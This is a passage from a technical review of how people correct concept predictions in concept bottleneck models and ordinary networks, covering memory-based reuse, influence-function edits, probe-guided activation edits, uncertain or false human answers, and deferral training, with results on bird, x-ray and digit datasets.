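On CUB, the model needed a closer match to reuse a correction than to ask a question, as one might expect. The distance limit was 3.5 for reuse and 10 or 11 for asking. On the coloured digits, asking required the closer match, with limits of 3 or 4 for asking and 7 to 8.5 for reuse, so the model could overwrite concepts on an image that it wouldn't have flagged for a person.

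### Permanent changes to the model

A permanent edit changes the network's weights and so affects every later input. The approach most like an ordinary correction is to add the corrected case to the training data. Retraining after every correction would be slow, so Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimate the result with influence functions, which approximate how a change in the training data would change the trained weights. For added examples, the update to the concept predictor is

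new g ≈ g − H⁻¹ × (sum of the new examples' loss gradients)

Here g stands for the concept predictor's weights. The gradients give the direction in which the new examples would move these weights. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the original training loss, limits movement in directions that would hurt performance on the original data. A similar step then updates f.

On the knee x-rays, Lin and colleagues held back 10% of the training data and added it later. Updating the model took 2.5 minutes, while retraining took 324, and the two resulting models scored almost the same. But the added x-rays were a random sample, not cases a radiologist had corrected because the model got them wrong.

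A person can also edit the label predictor directly. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2023) converts an ordinary trained network into a CBM by finding a direction for each concept in the network's internal values and fitting a linear label predictor to the resulting scores. If the model relies on a concept it shouldn't, a user can set that concept's weight to zero for one label. For example, if every training photograph of a keyboard also shows a cat, the model may learn to treat cats as evidence of keyboards, and a user can set the weight of "cat" to zero for the label "keyboard".

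Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this with 30 machine-learning researchers and practitioners in nine such scenarios. In each, participants saw the ten concepts that counted most towards the affected label and removed the ones they thought would mislead the model. On average, they took 34 seconds and removed between three and four concepts. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, whereas removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. Few results in the field come from real people making the changes. These figures cover only the affected class, so they don't show whether the edits reduced accuracy on the others.

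These edits repair a different fault from the one CB2M addresses. The cat detector may work perfectly while f wrongly counts cats as evidence. If g misreads throats in shadow, removing the throat's weight stops the error from affecting the label, but it also discards g's correct readings of throats.

Removing concepts can also leave a model with too little information to classify accurately. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025), six users removed background concepts from a post-hoc CBM that distinguishes water birds from land birds. Its accuracy on the group it classified worst, such as water birds photographed on land, fell from 25.8% to 13.9%. Ordinary retraining raised this to 33.2%, but the model then relied on new background cues, including "bamboo" for land birds. The paper's method, CBDebug, gives more weight to training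 images that break the link between background and label, and adds unwanted backgrounds to images that follow it. This raised worst-group accuracy to 51.9%, though the result varied widely between sessions.

*Intervening in Black Box*, a 2025 conference paper by Xiong, Dong and colleagues, uses a CBM to repair an ordinary network. Other methods let people correct concepts in such a network one input at a time, but this one changes the network's weights. It first finds the classes that the network most often confuses and trains a small CBM to imitate the network's outputs for those classes. It then calculates which concepts most often count against the right class or in favour of a wrong one, and sets the CBM's weights for those concepts to zero. Finally, it trains the original network to match the edited CBM on the confused classes and its own earlier predictions on the others.

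Accuracy rose by about one point on average and by at most 2.64 points, from 80.92% to 83.56% on CIFAR-10. No person chooses which concepts to remove, but in a separate study, 30 volunteers judged the removed concepts to be plausible sources of confusion. The choice of concepts explains only part of the gain. In six comparisons, removing random concepts also raised accuracy every time, by an average of 0.3 points, compared with 0.7 for the chosen concepts. The gain from removing random concepts probably comes from the rest of the procedure, which trains the network further on validation images.

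### When two inputs only look alike

All these methods assume that what was true of one input will be true of similar inputs. Suppose a photograph of a song sparrow in the same light follows the photograph of the white-throated sparrow with its throat in shadow. The concept predictor g gives both birds the same values, including 0.1 for the white throat. For the song sparrow, the low throat value and the predicted species are both correct.

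If the two encodings are close, CB2M copies "white throat" from the first bird to the second. The score rises from −1.6 to 1.1, and the model now predicts the wrong species with 75% confidence. If the user had corrected all three concepts, the copied values would have raised that confidence to 92%. Steinmann and colleagues mention in the 2023 version of their paper that they used full corrections for convenience. After a full correction, the new photograph affects the label only by determining which stored case the model copies.

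A stricter distance limit can't separate two birds with the same encoding. Let q be the share of birds with that encoding that are white-throated sparrows, for which the corrected value is right. Reuse changes the share of these birds the model gets right from 1 − q to q, so it helps only if q is above one half. But if most such birds in the training data had white throats, g would normally have learned to predict a white throat without the correction. Reuse should therefore help mainly when g learned the wrong value from the training data or when the new inputs differ from that data.

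The experiments fit this explanation. Reuse helped when nines were rare, colours were misleading or the digits came from a new source. When Steinmann and colleagues trained the model on ordinary handwritten digits, its few mistakes were isolated cases. No image was similar enough to a stored mistake for its correction to be reused, and accuracy stayed at 97.7%.

CB2M's main protection is the rule that reuse must not lower overall accuracy when the limit is set. This still allows a correction to fix the classification of ten birds and spoil that of ten others. In the first three tests, between 0.8% and 3.2% of the images that the model had classified correctly received a stored correction. On the coloured digits, these images made up about a fifth of all those that received one, and 14% of the images that received a correction had a wrong label after reuse, compared with 39% on the house numbers.

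The risk also grows as the memory fills up, because more new inputs fall close to some stored mistake. Steinmann and colleagues found that accuracy on the images with reused corrections declined. They suggest combining the corrections from several similar mistakes instead of copying the correction from the nearest one, but they haven't tested this. Asking a person avoids the problem, provided that the person can see the song sparrow's throat, but that person then has to do the work that reusing a correction would have saved.

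Adding the corrected sparrow to the training data offers a different kind of protection. The song sparrows already in the data counteract the change, and because the update alters g, the network may learn to tell the two birds apart. This could be why fine-tuning beat the memory by 13 points on the coloured digits. But one correction among thousands of training examples will barely change the model, so a user may have to fix the same mistake many times before it disappears.

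Removing the throat's weight treats both shadowed birds alike and also harms birds in good light. A white-throated sparrow whose concepts were all predicted perfectly would score 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the model would call it a song sparrow. Yuksekgonul and colleagues reduce this damage by increasing the label's remaining positive weights until they add up to the original positive total. The yellow spot's weight would rise from 2 to 5 and the bird's score to 2.5, but the model would then depend heavily on the spot. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also limit each edit to one label, so a concept removed for keyboards still counts for other objects. CBDebug lacks this protection because its users mark a concept as unwanted for the whole task.

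Xiong and colleagues protect the classes outside the confused set by training the network to keep its earlier predictions for them. That wouldn't help the song sparrow, since two species that the model mixes up would both be in the set. The protection is also incomplete for other classes. Across three networks tested on flower photographs, 52 of the 144 newly corrected images involved none of the confused classes. The edit improved these predictions, but it was meant to leave them unchanged. When Xiong and colleagues edited all the classes at once, most of the benefit disappeared.

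## Correcting concepts in networks without a labelled bottleneck

Permanent edits can repair a network that has no concept layer, but a radiologist looking at one x-ray wants to change one finding for that x-ray only. Without a concept layer, the radiologist has no concept value to overwrite. Researchers can train a probe, a small model that predicts a concept from the network's internal activations. But Koh and colleagues objected in 2020 that, even with an accurate probe, nobody knows which activations to alter in order to correct one concept and leave everything else as it was.

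A probe condenses hundreds or thousands of activations into one number, so many different sets of activations give the same reading. Raising the reading for "white throat" means choosing one of the many sets that would give the higher value, and the choice may also change what the network computes about the bill or the background. Koh and colleagues' probes were also less accurate than a bottleneck, getting 9% of the concept values wrong on CUB, compared with 3% for the CBMs.

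### Finding nearby activations that match the correction

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose choosing the set of activations closest to the original. They split a trained network at one layer. The first part, h, turns the input x into activations z = h(x), and the rest of the network, r, turns z into a label. A correction then takes three steps:

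1. Using a small set of examples with concept labels, train a probe q to predict the concepts from z. This happens once.
2. For a new input, search for activations z′ that are close to z and from which the probe reads the person's values, c′.
3. Run r on z′ to get the new label.

Ideally, the search would minimise the distance d(z, z′) under the condition that q(z′) = c′. A probe that outputs probabilities never quite reaches 0 or 1, however, so Laguna and colleagues minimise a looser objective:

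λ × L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

L is the usual concept loss, which is small when the probe's readings match the person's values, and d is normally the Euclidean distance. A larger λ gives more weight to matching the person's values and less to keeping the activations close to the original.

Suppose a network has a single linear probe with a weight vector of length 5, and the probe gives a white throat a probability of 10%. When a user marks the throat as white, the search moves the activations along the weight vector and stops when the probability reaches 1 − 1/(5λ). At λ = 0.8, the value used in most of the experiments, the probability rises to 75% after a move of 0.66. At λ = 3.2, it rises to 94% after a move of 0.98. At λ = 0.2, the correction has no effect because the distance penalty outweighs any improvement in the probe's prediction.

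With several concepts, c′ contains the person's values for the corrected ones and the probe's original readings for the rest. A change that raises the throat reading is therefore penalized if it also shifts the bill reading. This partly answers Koh and colleagues' objection, but it covers only the listed concepts as measured by the probe, so unlabelled features can still change.

### Intervenability

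To measure how well a network responds to such corrections, Laguna and colleagues define its intervenability as the expected drop in label loss:

intervenability = E[ℓ(r(z), y) − ℓ(r(z′), y)]

Here ℓ is the label loss and y is the true label. E averages over the examples and over the values c′ that people might supply, which depend on the selection policy. The same formula works for a CBM if the predicted and corrected concept values replace z and z′. In Lai and colleagues' terms for CBMs, intervenability is useful gain minus harm.

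A low score doesn't always mean the network is flawed. If the concepts are unrelated to the label, a good network shouldn't use them. If the activations already match the true concepts almost perfectly, supplying the true values adds little.

The formula has a gradient, so Laguna and colleagues can also train a network to respond better. Their general fine-tuning loss is

(1 − β) × ℓ(r(z), y) + β × ℓ(r(z′), y)

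During fine-tuning, the procedure sets a random half of the concepts in each example to their true values. In the experiments, β is 1, which removes the first term, and training changes only r. Because h stays fixed, the probe remains valid and other software can keep using the same activations.

### Results on artificial data, animals and chest x-rays

An oracle supplied the corrections in all these experiments. The artificial data had 30 concepts that fully determined a yes-or-no label. Corrections improved the original network but helped a CBM much more. After fine-tuning, the network responded to corrections about as well as the CBM.

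When Laguna and colleagues made the label also depend on 90 concepts that were not on the list, the ordinary network beat the CBM, because its activations could carry the missing information. Fine-tuning made corrections to the network more effective and kept it ahead of the CBM. Corrections lowered the performance of a post-hoc CBM similar to Yuksekgonul and colleagues' design.

Corrections also improved networks that had not been fine-tuned on AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs, and on CUB. Fine-tuning made the improvement larger on both datasets. On AwA2, the fine-tuned network overtook the CBM. On CUB, fine-tuning noticeably lowered performance before any correction, which Laguna and colleagues attribute to a weak association between the network's activations and the bird concepts.

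The medical experiments used two similar collections of chest x-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, with the same task and 13 findings as the CooP experiments. On both collections, corrections did not help the networks that had not been fine-tuned, even though a single confirmed abnormality almost determines the label. Laguna and colleagues suggest that these networks may not rely much on the concepts. After fine-tuning, corrections clearly helped, and the networks outperformed the CBMs.

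Fine-tuning left the activations and the probe unchanged, so the improvement must come from r, which learned to respond to the edits. People can correct the fine-tuned network, but its response doesn't show that the original network used the findings. In principle, r could learn to treat a shift in any fixed direction as a signal that someone has confirmed pneumonia. Laguna and colleagues tried a more direct signal, giving r the concept values as extra inputs, with 0.5 for "unknown", but corrections helped less than in their own fine-tuned network.

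The table shows performance before any correction. The ranking score measures how reliably the model ranks positive examples above negative ones. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Model | Artificial data, ranking | Artificial data, Brier | MIMIC-CXR, ranking | MIMIC-CXR, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched network | 68.6% | 0.460 | 78.9% | 0.444 |
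| Joint CBM | 71.3% | 0.410 | 76.5% | 0.427 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 70.7% | 0.285 | 80.1% | 0.301 |
| Fine-tuned network | 69.5% | 0.285 | 80.8% | 0.314 |

Fine-tuning made the predicted probabilities much more reliable, mainly by reducing overconfidence. The post-hoc CBM had an equal or better Brier score, so fine-tuning wasn't the only way to achieve this. But the additional training data can't fully explain the improvement, because two other fine-tuned versions of the x-ray network were trained on the same data and scored 0.450 and 0.459.

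The method needs concept labels only for the data used to train the probe and fine-tune the network, whereas a CBM normally needs them for its whole training set. The main experiments still used about 7,500 labelled animal photographs or 5,400 labelled chest x-rays. On the artificial data, corrections remained effective with 0.5% of the usual annotated set, or about 50 examples. Laguna and colleagues did not repeat this test on photographs or x-rays, where concepts are harder to separate from their surroundings.

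### When the probe follows a correlate

A probe trained on few examples can reach good accuracy without learning the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed this on ResNet50, a standard image network, in *Probing the Probes*. They trained a probe for each of 148 objects, such as "horse", with 50 images that contained the object and 50 that didn't. They then collected 50 images without a horse that the horse probe had mistaken for horse images, and trained a second probe with these as its only positive examples.

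The second probe was trained without any labelled horses. Probes trained this way still recognised their objects 74% of the time, compared with 81% for normal probes and 50% for guessing. The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean identical directions). The normal probes for "sink" and "toilet", objects that tend to appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a normal probe's accuracy comes from things that merely accompany the object.

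If a horse probe partly responds to fences and fields, a user who marks "horse" as present will push the activations towards fences and fields too. The predicted label may still improve, because these usually accompany horses, but the correction will add false information when the horse is in a street. Koh and colleagues' CBMs can also learn correlates, but their label predictor receives only the concept's value, which a correction replaces. In an ordinary network, the correction also changes whatever else shares the probe's direction. The risk is greatest when the annotated set is small, and the method's main attraction is that it can work with small sets.

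### When the network ignores the edit

A probe can also read a concept from activations that the rest of the network hardly uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an experiment that broke a model's activations into separate features and removed some of them. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour, while removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the model's output far more often.

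Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how ordinary probe training can favour the wrong features. They study linear probes that predict a number. If v is one of the main directions along which the activations vary independently, the probe's weight on it is

weight = covariance of v with the target / (variance of v + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. This λ is unrelated to the one in the search for z′. Without the penalty, a direction with very little variance can get a huge weight from a small chance covariance.

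In an invented example, direction A has a variance of 1 and a covariance with the target of 0.5, while direction B has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, A gets a weight of 0.5 and B a weight of 10. With λ/n at 0.1, the weights fall to 0.45 and 0.01.

This matters because the search looks for the shortest move that gives the requested reading. To raise the unpenalised probe's reading by 1, the shortest move changes A by 0.005 and B by 0.1. The probe's reading is now correct, but A, the direction that carries most of the real information, has barely moved. B has moved ten standard deviations and may lie far outside the range the network normally produces. With the penalised weights, the shortest move is almost entirely in A.

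Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, a language model, by probing for the birth years of 8,000 named people. They took the activations for one person and replaced the component along the probe's direction with that of another person. The model should then predict the second person's birth decade. The probe trained without a penalty read the birth years most accurately, but swapping along its direction left the squared error at 13.7, the same as with no swap. A penalised probe, with λ chosen by the effect of its edits, reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 they got by training a direction on the results of such swaps.

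Overfitting can't fully explain the failure, because it also occurred in a small model for which Emneby and colleagues could enumerate every possible input. They recommend choosing the penalty by how well edits work rather than by the probe's accuracy. Their experiments involved numbers in language models, so they don't show why corrections failed on the chest x-rays, but a poorly chosen direction is one possible cause. A developer could check for this by comparing probes with different penalties on the annotated set.

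### When the edit leaves the network's normal range

Even an edit in the right direction can produce activations that no real image would. The rest of the network has never processed such activations, so its response may be uninformative. Laguna and colleagues checked for this on artificial data by plotting activations before and after corrections. At λ = 0.2, most edited activations stayed close to the originals, but at 0.4 many lay outside the normal range. The main experiments used 0.8. Larger values made corrections more effective, so a developer has to balance effectiveness against how realistic the edited activations are.

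The effect of corrections also depends on how "close" is defined. When Laguna and colleagues replaced the Euclidean distance with the cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors, corrections slightly lowered the untouched network's ranking score on AwA2. The fine-tuned network still benefited. One likely reason is that fine-tuning trains r on edited activations.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many editing methods often push activations outside their normal range. Its artificial examples show that an edit can produce the expected output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use, or change behaviour in ways that appear only on other inputs. A correct label after an intervention is therefore weak evidence that the network has registered the corrected concept. One possible remedy, which *Right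 Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes in its review of earlier work, is to train a generative model on normal activations and use it to move edited ones back towards the normal range.

The search also resembles an adversarial attack, which looks for a tiny change to an image that makes a classifier give a chosen answer. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) adapts an attack algorithm to control image generators, searching for a small change to the generator's internal values that makes a concept predictor output the requested concepts. The user can check the result by looking at the picture, for example to see whether the person is now smiling. Nobody can inspect a classifier's edited activations in this way, so the probe both guides the edit and measures its success.

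### Concept scores with no true value

Some newer models have a concept layer but no human concept labels. They take their concepts from a language model and score them with a vision-language model such as CLIP. A person may know that a bird has a white throat, but there is no correct score to enter for "white throat", and a value of 1 may be far too low or too high on the model's scale.

In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to correct concepts in a model of this kind. The model computes concept scores for the image and for the name of each possible class, and sets negative scores to zero. To compare the image with a class, it multiplies the two scores for each concept and adds up the five largest products, after adjusting for the overall size of the scores. A concept therefore counts towards a class only if both the image and the class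 name have a positive score for it.

Their preferred correction doesn't replace a score but adds a fixed amount to it:

new score = old score + s × δ

δ is the 90th percentile of the positive image scores, about 6.6 on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and 2.2 on CUB, and s sets the strength. The model applies this offset to every concept marked as present and recomputes the label. Unlike Koh and colleagues' percentile rule, an offset can't lower the score of a concept that a person has just confirmed. It also preserves the differences between strong and weak concepts. The table shows label accuracy under each method.

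| Change to the image's concept scores | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| replace every score with 0 or 1 | 49.4% | 58.6% |
| set all concepts not marked present to 0 | 50.7% | 52.5% |
| add 0.5 × δ to concepts marked present | 87.1% | 83.2% |
| add 1 × δ | 84.7% | 77.2% |
| add 2 × δ | 77.3% | 71.7% |
| add 0.5 × δ to shuffled concepts | 81.1% | 53.5% |

Replacing the scores with 0s and 1s worked very badly because it discarded the strength of each score and treated every unmarked concept as absent. On ImageNet, the mild offset corrected 41% of the errors and made 2.7% of the correct labels wrong. Doubling the offset corrected 51% of the errors but made 7.8% of the correct labels wrong. On CUB, the mild offset corrected 61% of the errors and made 9.9% of the correct labels wrong.

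These gains don't show how much a person could help, because the corrections relied on the right answer. To find which concepts were present in each image, Shi and colleagues used an object detector to search only for those that a language model had listed for the image's true class. A photograph of a barber chair could get an offset for a concept on the "barber chair" list, but not for one that appeared only on another class's list.

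Their diagnostic test suggests that this information accounts for much of the gain. On ImageNet, they removed the scores of all concepts outside the true class's list, without indicating which of the remaining concepts were present. This alone raised accuracy from 81.9% to 86.5%, nearly as much as the offset did. The shuffled control shows that the offsets must go to the right concepts, but shuffling breaks their links with the image and with the true class at the same time, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from each.

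A person marking everything visible would also choose different concepts. In a human audit, 73% of sampled high-scoring concepts outside the true class's list were present in the image. Offsets for these concepts could favour other classes. Estimating the benefit of real corrections would require the detector or person to choose from the whole vocabulary without knowing the class. With 4,751 concepts on ImageNet, that would require a good selection policy.

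Shi and colleagues also edited the concept scores of the class names. The model had mistaken one image for a barbershop because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although no such sign was visible. Setting this concept's score to zero for the class "barbershop" corrected the prediction. In another test, they gave "a customer" the same score for "barbershop" and "barber chair", which corrected five predictions in a sample of 100 images but made two correct ones wrong. Such an edit changes the model's description of a class, so it affects later images too unless the user undoes it.

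### Corrections in words

If the label predictor can read text, a person can make corrections in ordinary language. *Chat-CBM* (2025) describes a model that passes its concepts to a large language model, which chooses the label. A user can say that "forest" is wrong, mention a feather on the bird's head that isn't on the concept list, or ask the model to ignore size. Users don't have to set a numerical value, and they can add missing concepts, which an ordinary CBM has no place for.

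*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir et al., 2026) uses no concept list. An existing model that handles both images and text writes several captions for each image, usually five. Software removes class names from the captions, and a text classifier predicts the label from each caption and averages the results. The classifier never receives the image, so a user can read and edit all of its input.

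To test interventions, Cagliyan and colleagues took the 20 classes with the most errors in each dataset. For every test image from these classes, they inserted one phrase into the captions and reran the same classifier.

| Dataset | Original captions | With the inserted phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 60.6% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.3% | 75.2% |
| CUB | 41.7% | 55.5% |

Cagliyan and colleagues describe these gains of 12.2 to 13.8 points as the result of human intervention, but no people took part. Instead, the procedure inserted the top-ranked concept of each image's true class. It had ranked the concepts by deleting phrases from the training captions and measuring how much the score for the correct class fell. The inserted phrase was therefore already known to be the one the classifier associated most strongly with the correct answer.

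Nobody checked whether the phrase was true of the image either. If the top phrase for a species is "white throat", the procedure adds it to the caption even if the photograph was taken from behind. Only a user who already knew the species could choose this phrase, and that user wouldn't need the model. The test shows that editing captions affects the classifier's predictions, but it doesn't measure how much a person could improve them by describing what they see.

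Even with this advantage, 44.5% of the selected bird photographs still had the wrong label. The original captions may be part of the problem, because inserting a correct phrase doesn't remove a false one. If a caption wrongly describes a brown throat, the classifier receives both that description and the correction. A person could also delete the error, which might work better than the automatic insertion. Testing this would require showing people the image and its captions without the class name, and letting them correct only what they can see.

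## Corrections that are wrong or uncertain

Nearly all the corrections so far have come from an oracle. A person looking at a photograph will sometimes misread a concept, and sometimes the photograph doesn't show the concept at all.

### When an answer improves a concept

Suppose the model is right about a yes-or-no concept with probability m, and the person is right with probability h. Overwriting the prediction replaces the model's accuracy with the person's, so the expected change is h − m. The break-even point is h = m. If the two make mistakes independently, the person is right in this share of their disagreements:

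h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + m(1 − h)]

On CUB, the model gets about 97% of concept values right. A person who is right 90% of the time would be right in only 22% of disagreements with the model. If that person filled in all 112 concepts, the number of wrong values per photograph would rise from about three to eleven. But on a concept where the model is no better than chance, the same person would be right in 90% of disagreements.

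A person's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether their corrections can help. In an invented example, a photograph has 100 concept values, and the model's predictions for ten of them are uncertain.

| | 90 clear values | 10 uncertain values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 89 right | 6 right | 95% |
| Anna | 81 right | 9 right | 90% |
| Ben | 85 right | 5 right | 90% |

Both people are less accurate than the model overall. If Anna answers only the ten uncertain questions, the number of correct values rises from 95 to 98, but if Ben answers them, it falls to 94. Ben's case may be more realistic, because a tail in deep shadow is hard for anyone to make out. The most uncertain concepts are the ones where m is low, but h may be low for them too.

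### Two correctors with the same average

*Measuring What Matters* tests this with its cartoon robots. Besides the oracle, it uses two fallible sources of corrections: a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on every concept, and a large language model that looks at the picture. The language model also averages about 80% but does no better than chance on knees. The table gives the plain CBM's label accuracy with the seven concepts from the rule.

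| Source of corrections | None | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

Across this concept list and the one based on a limited sample, the expert recovered 42% of the oracle's gain and the language model recovered 11%. The difference comes from their answers about knees, the concept that most often needs correcting. When the experimenters swapped only those answers, the two sources' gains also swapped.

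The expert helped most with a single correction. After that, the policy probably moved on to concepts that the detectors already got right more than 80% of the time, so the expert's answers did more harm than good. Models that gained less from perfect corrections could more easily end up worse off with the expert's. Averaged over the three budgets, perfect corrections raised ProbCBM's accuracy by 1.7 points, while the expert's lowered it by 2.6. The concept embedding model gained 4.6 points from perfect corrections but only 0.6 from the expert's.

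Passing the break-even point on a concept doesn't guarantee a better final prediction. When CLIP supplied the concept labels for training, correcting every concept to its true value cut the plain CBM's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. *Measuring What Matters* also reports a similar drop when the corrector repeated the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. Accuracy fell because rounding destroyed the leaked information the model relied on.

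### Asking people how sure they are

One remedy is to let people express doubt. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool for this called UElic. It shows a photograph of a bird and a question about it, such as what colour its back is. The person selects the plausible answers and drags a bar for each to show how likely it is. On the crowdsourcing site Prolific, 89 people each answered all 28 questions for two CUB photographs. The resulting dataset, CUB-S, contains 4,984 graded answers.

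A graded answer replaces the model's own probability. If someone is 70% sure of a white throat, a plain CBM receives 0.7 and an embedding model mixes 70% of v⁺ with 30% of v⁻. An unsure answer can therefore erase good evidence. In the earlier photograph of a white-throated sparrow from behind, the model inferred a white throat with 90% probability and gave the right species 83%. A user who can't see the throat and enters 0.5 lowers that to 60% without adding any information. This is better than the 25% from entering 0, but worse than leaving the prediction alone.

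Collins and colleagues first simulated uncertainty with sets of ten handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, where the label is the number of ones. The concept value for a 1 is a random number between 1 − δ and 1, and the value for a 0 is between 0 and δ, so a larger δ means more uncertainty. They blended each digit's image with the opposite digit to match. CBMs and embedding models trained without uncertainty benefited much less from corrections as δ grew. Above δ = 0.5, some corrections fall on the wrong side of 0.5, so the test mixes uncertainty with error. Training on moderately uncertain concept values made the models more robust, but training on very uncertain ones did harm.

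CUB's original crowdworkers rated their confidence on a coarser scale of "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", so a designer has to turn "probably" into a number. The designer must also decide whether someone who answers "probably" for a dagger-shaped bill thinks every other shape is possible or only the most similar one. Both choices affected accuracy after corrections, sometimes dramatically. On CheXpert, where about 5% of the annotations are "uncertain", representing "uncertain" with any value above 0 worked better than using 0, since f could then distinguish it from a clear "absent".

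The real answers in CUB-S were hard for the embedding models to use. Even when the Skyline policy, which has access to the correct species, picked the questions, some answers turned a correct label into a wrong one. Models trained on uncertain concept values did better, but they still gained less from the real answers than from certain, perfect ones. Collins and colleagues show these results only as curves.

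People also tended to misjudge their own certainty, giving likely options too high a probability and unlikely ones too low. The most common answers were exactly 0 and 100, and many people left the bar at 50, its default position.

The poor results have other causes besides doubt. The study judged answers against the majority values for each species, which agree with individual crowdworkers' marks on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A participant who truthfully reported that a bird's back was out of view could therefore count as badly calibrated, and f had been trained on values for the species' typical back. The photographs were also unusually difficult, because about half were ones that every tested version of both model types had misclassified.

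### Training a model to defer

Uncertainty-based policies choose which concept to ask a person about based on how uncertain the model is. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) also takes into account how accurate the person is likely to be. Each concept classifier has a third output, "defer", besides "present" and "absent". If "defer" scores highest, a person supplies the concept's value. The label classifier can also defer, so a person may be asked for the final decision.

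Ideally, training would minimise the sum of these penalties over all concepts and the label:

- When the model answers, the penalty is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.
- When the model defers, the penalty is λ, plus 1 if the person is wrong.

The expected penalty is 1 − m for answering and λ + 1 − h for deferring. The model should therefore defer when

h − m > λ

This is the break-even rule with a penalty for using the person's time. Here h and m are the chances of being right about this concept on this input, so the rule would favor consulting Anna, but not Ben, about the uncertain values.

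Counting mistakes directly makes training intractable, so Pugnana and colleagues use a smooth loss that leads to the same decisions. For each concept or label, it is

−ln p(true value) − (1 − λ) × [person right] × ln p(defer) − λ × [person wrong] × Σₖ ln p(k)

The brackets equal 1 when the statement inside them is true and 0 otherwise, and k runs over the possible answers except "defer". The second term rewards deferring when the person is right. The third term shifts probability back to the model's own answers when the person is wrong.

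Suppose λ is 0 and a concept is present in 60% of images like the current one. If the person is right about 90% of such images, the loss is lowest when the outputs for "present", "absent" and "defer" are in the ratio 0.6 : 0.4 : 0.9, so the model defers. If the person is right about only half of them, the ratio is 0.6 : 0.4 : 0.5, and the model answers "present" itself.

Learning h requires both the person's answers and the true values for the training examples. The smooth loss is guaranteed to lead to the right decisions only if g and f are trained separately and each classifier has its own parameters.

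Pugnana and colleagues tested the method with people of different reliability:

- *Always right.* On artificial data with a perfect expert, the model handed over every label when λ was below 0.05. At 0.05 it decided about 30% of the labels itself, and at 0.15 about 83%. Its accuracy fell as λ rose but stayed above that of a plain CBM.
- *Fallible on the label.* On 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the label answers came from real annotators and the concept answers from an oracle. With λ at 0, accuracy reached 98.4% while the model still decided 82% of the labels. It was 91.9% when the model could defer only the label and 90.7% when it could defer only concepts. At λ = 0.5 it fell to 82.9%.
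- *Fallible on the concepts.* On CUB, simulated concept answers reflected the original crowdworkers' doubts, while an oracle supplied the species. Deferring concepts brought no gain over deferring the species alone, and concept accuracy levelled off at about 94.9%.

The CIFAR-10 result makes deferral look better than it should because the 16 concepts were defined for each class, so a perfect answer about a concept also gives information about the label. The CUB result is expected under the rule when people are seldom better than g. The study includes one CUB photograph where deferral helped, of a sparrow whose underparts were partly behind grass and whose back was barely visible. The model deferred five of the 112 concepts, and the simulated answers corrected the predicted species.

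The rule treats each concept separately and ignores how much f depends on it, so a person may have to judge a concept that cannot change the label. It also learns the strengths of one person or group, so a radiologist who is good at spotting fractures but poor at judging heart size would need a different rule from a colleague with the opposite strengths.

### Deliberately false corrections

Some false answers will get through any filter, and their effect depends on how strongly the model responds to corrections. In an appendix to the IntCEM paper, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues deliberately entered wrong values on CUB, a 22-concept version of CUB, and CelebA. IntCEM's accuracy dropped sharply after a few wrong values, and dropped further when its learned policy chose the concepts. They had expected this. Earlier tests had found ordinary embedding models fairly robust to false corrections,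 but IntCEM's training rewards a strong response to corrections and never includes a false one. The learned policy also selects the concepts with the most influence on the label, where a false value does the most damage.

Huang, Lai and Yue (2025), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, found a similar pattern in other models. They added a training penalty to an ordinary CBM that encourages the parts of the image network supporting the same concept to work as a group. On CUB, true corrections helped this model almost as much as they helped an ordinary CBM, and more than they helped an embedding model. False corrections to every concept hurt it more than they hurt the embedding model. The results on AwA2 and CelebA were similar, though they trained each model only once.

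An embedding model has some protection against false corrections because its vectors still carry information from the image afterward. In a plain CBM, overwriting every concept with a false value leaves f no other information. But the vectors alone can't explain the difference, since IntCEM also has them and was still vulnerable.

*REC-CBM* (2026) describes a model that grades students' written answers using a rubric. A teacher can change one of the rubric judgements and so change the grade. True edits improved the grades, while random and deliberately wrong edits made them worse. The model treats its rubric judgements as imperfect measurements, which makes the grade less sensitive to g's mistakes but also slightly reduces the gain from true edits.

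In a linear model, reducing a concept's weight shrinks the benefit of a true correction and the damage from a false one in the same proportion. The model can keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the damage only if it can distinguish corrections that are probably true from those that are probably false.

### Weighing an answer against other evidence

If the person's errors are independent of the model's, Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the two. For an answer of "present" from someone who is right with probability h:

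new odds = model's odds × h / (1 − h)

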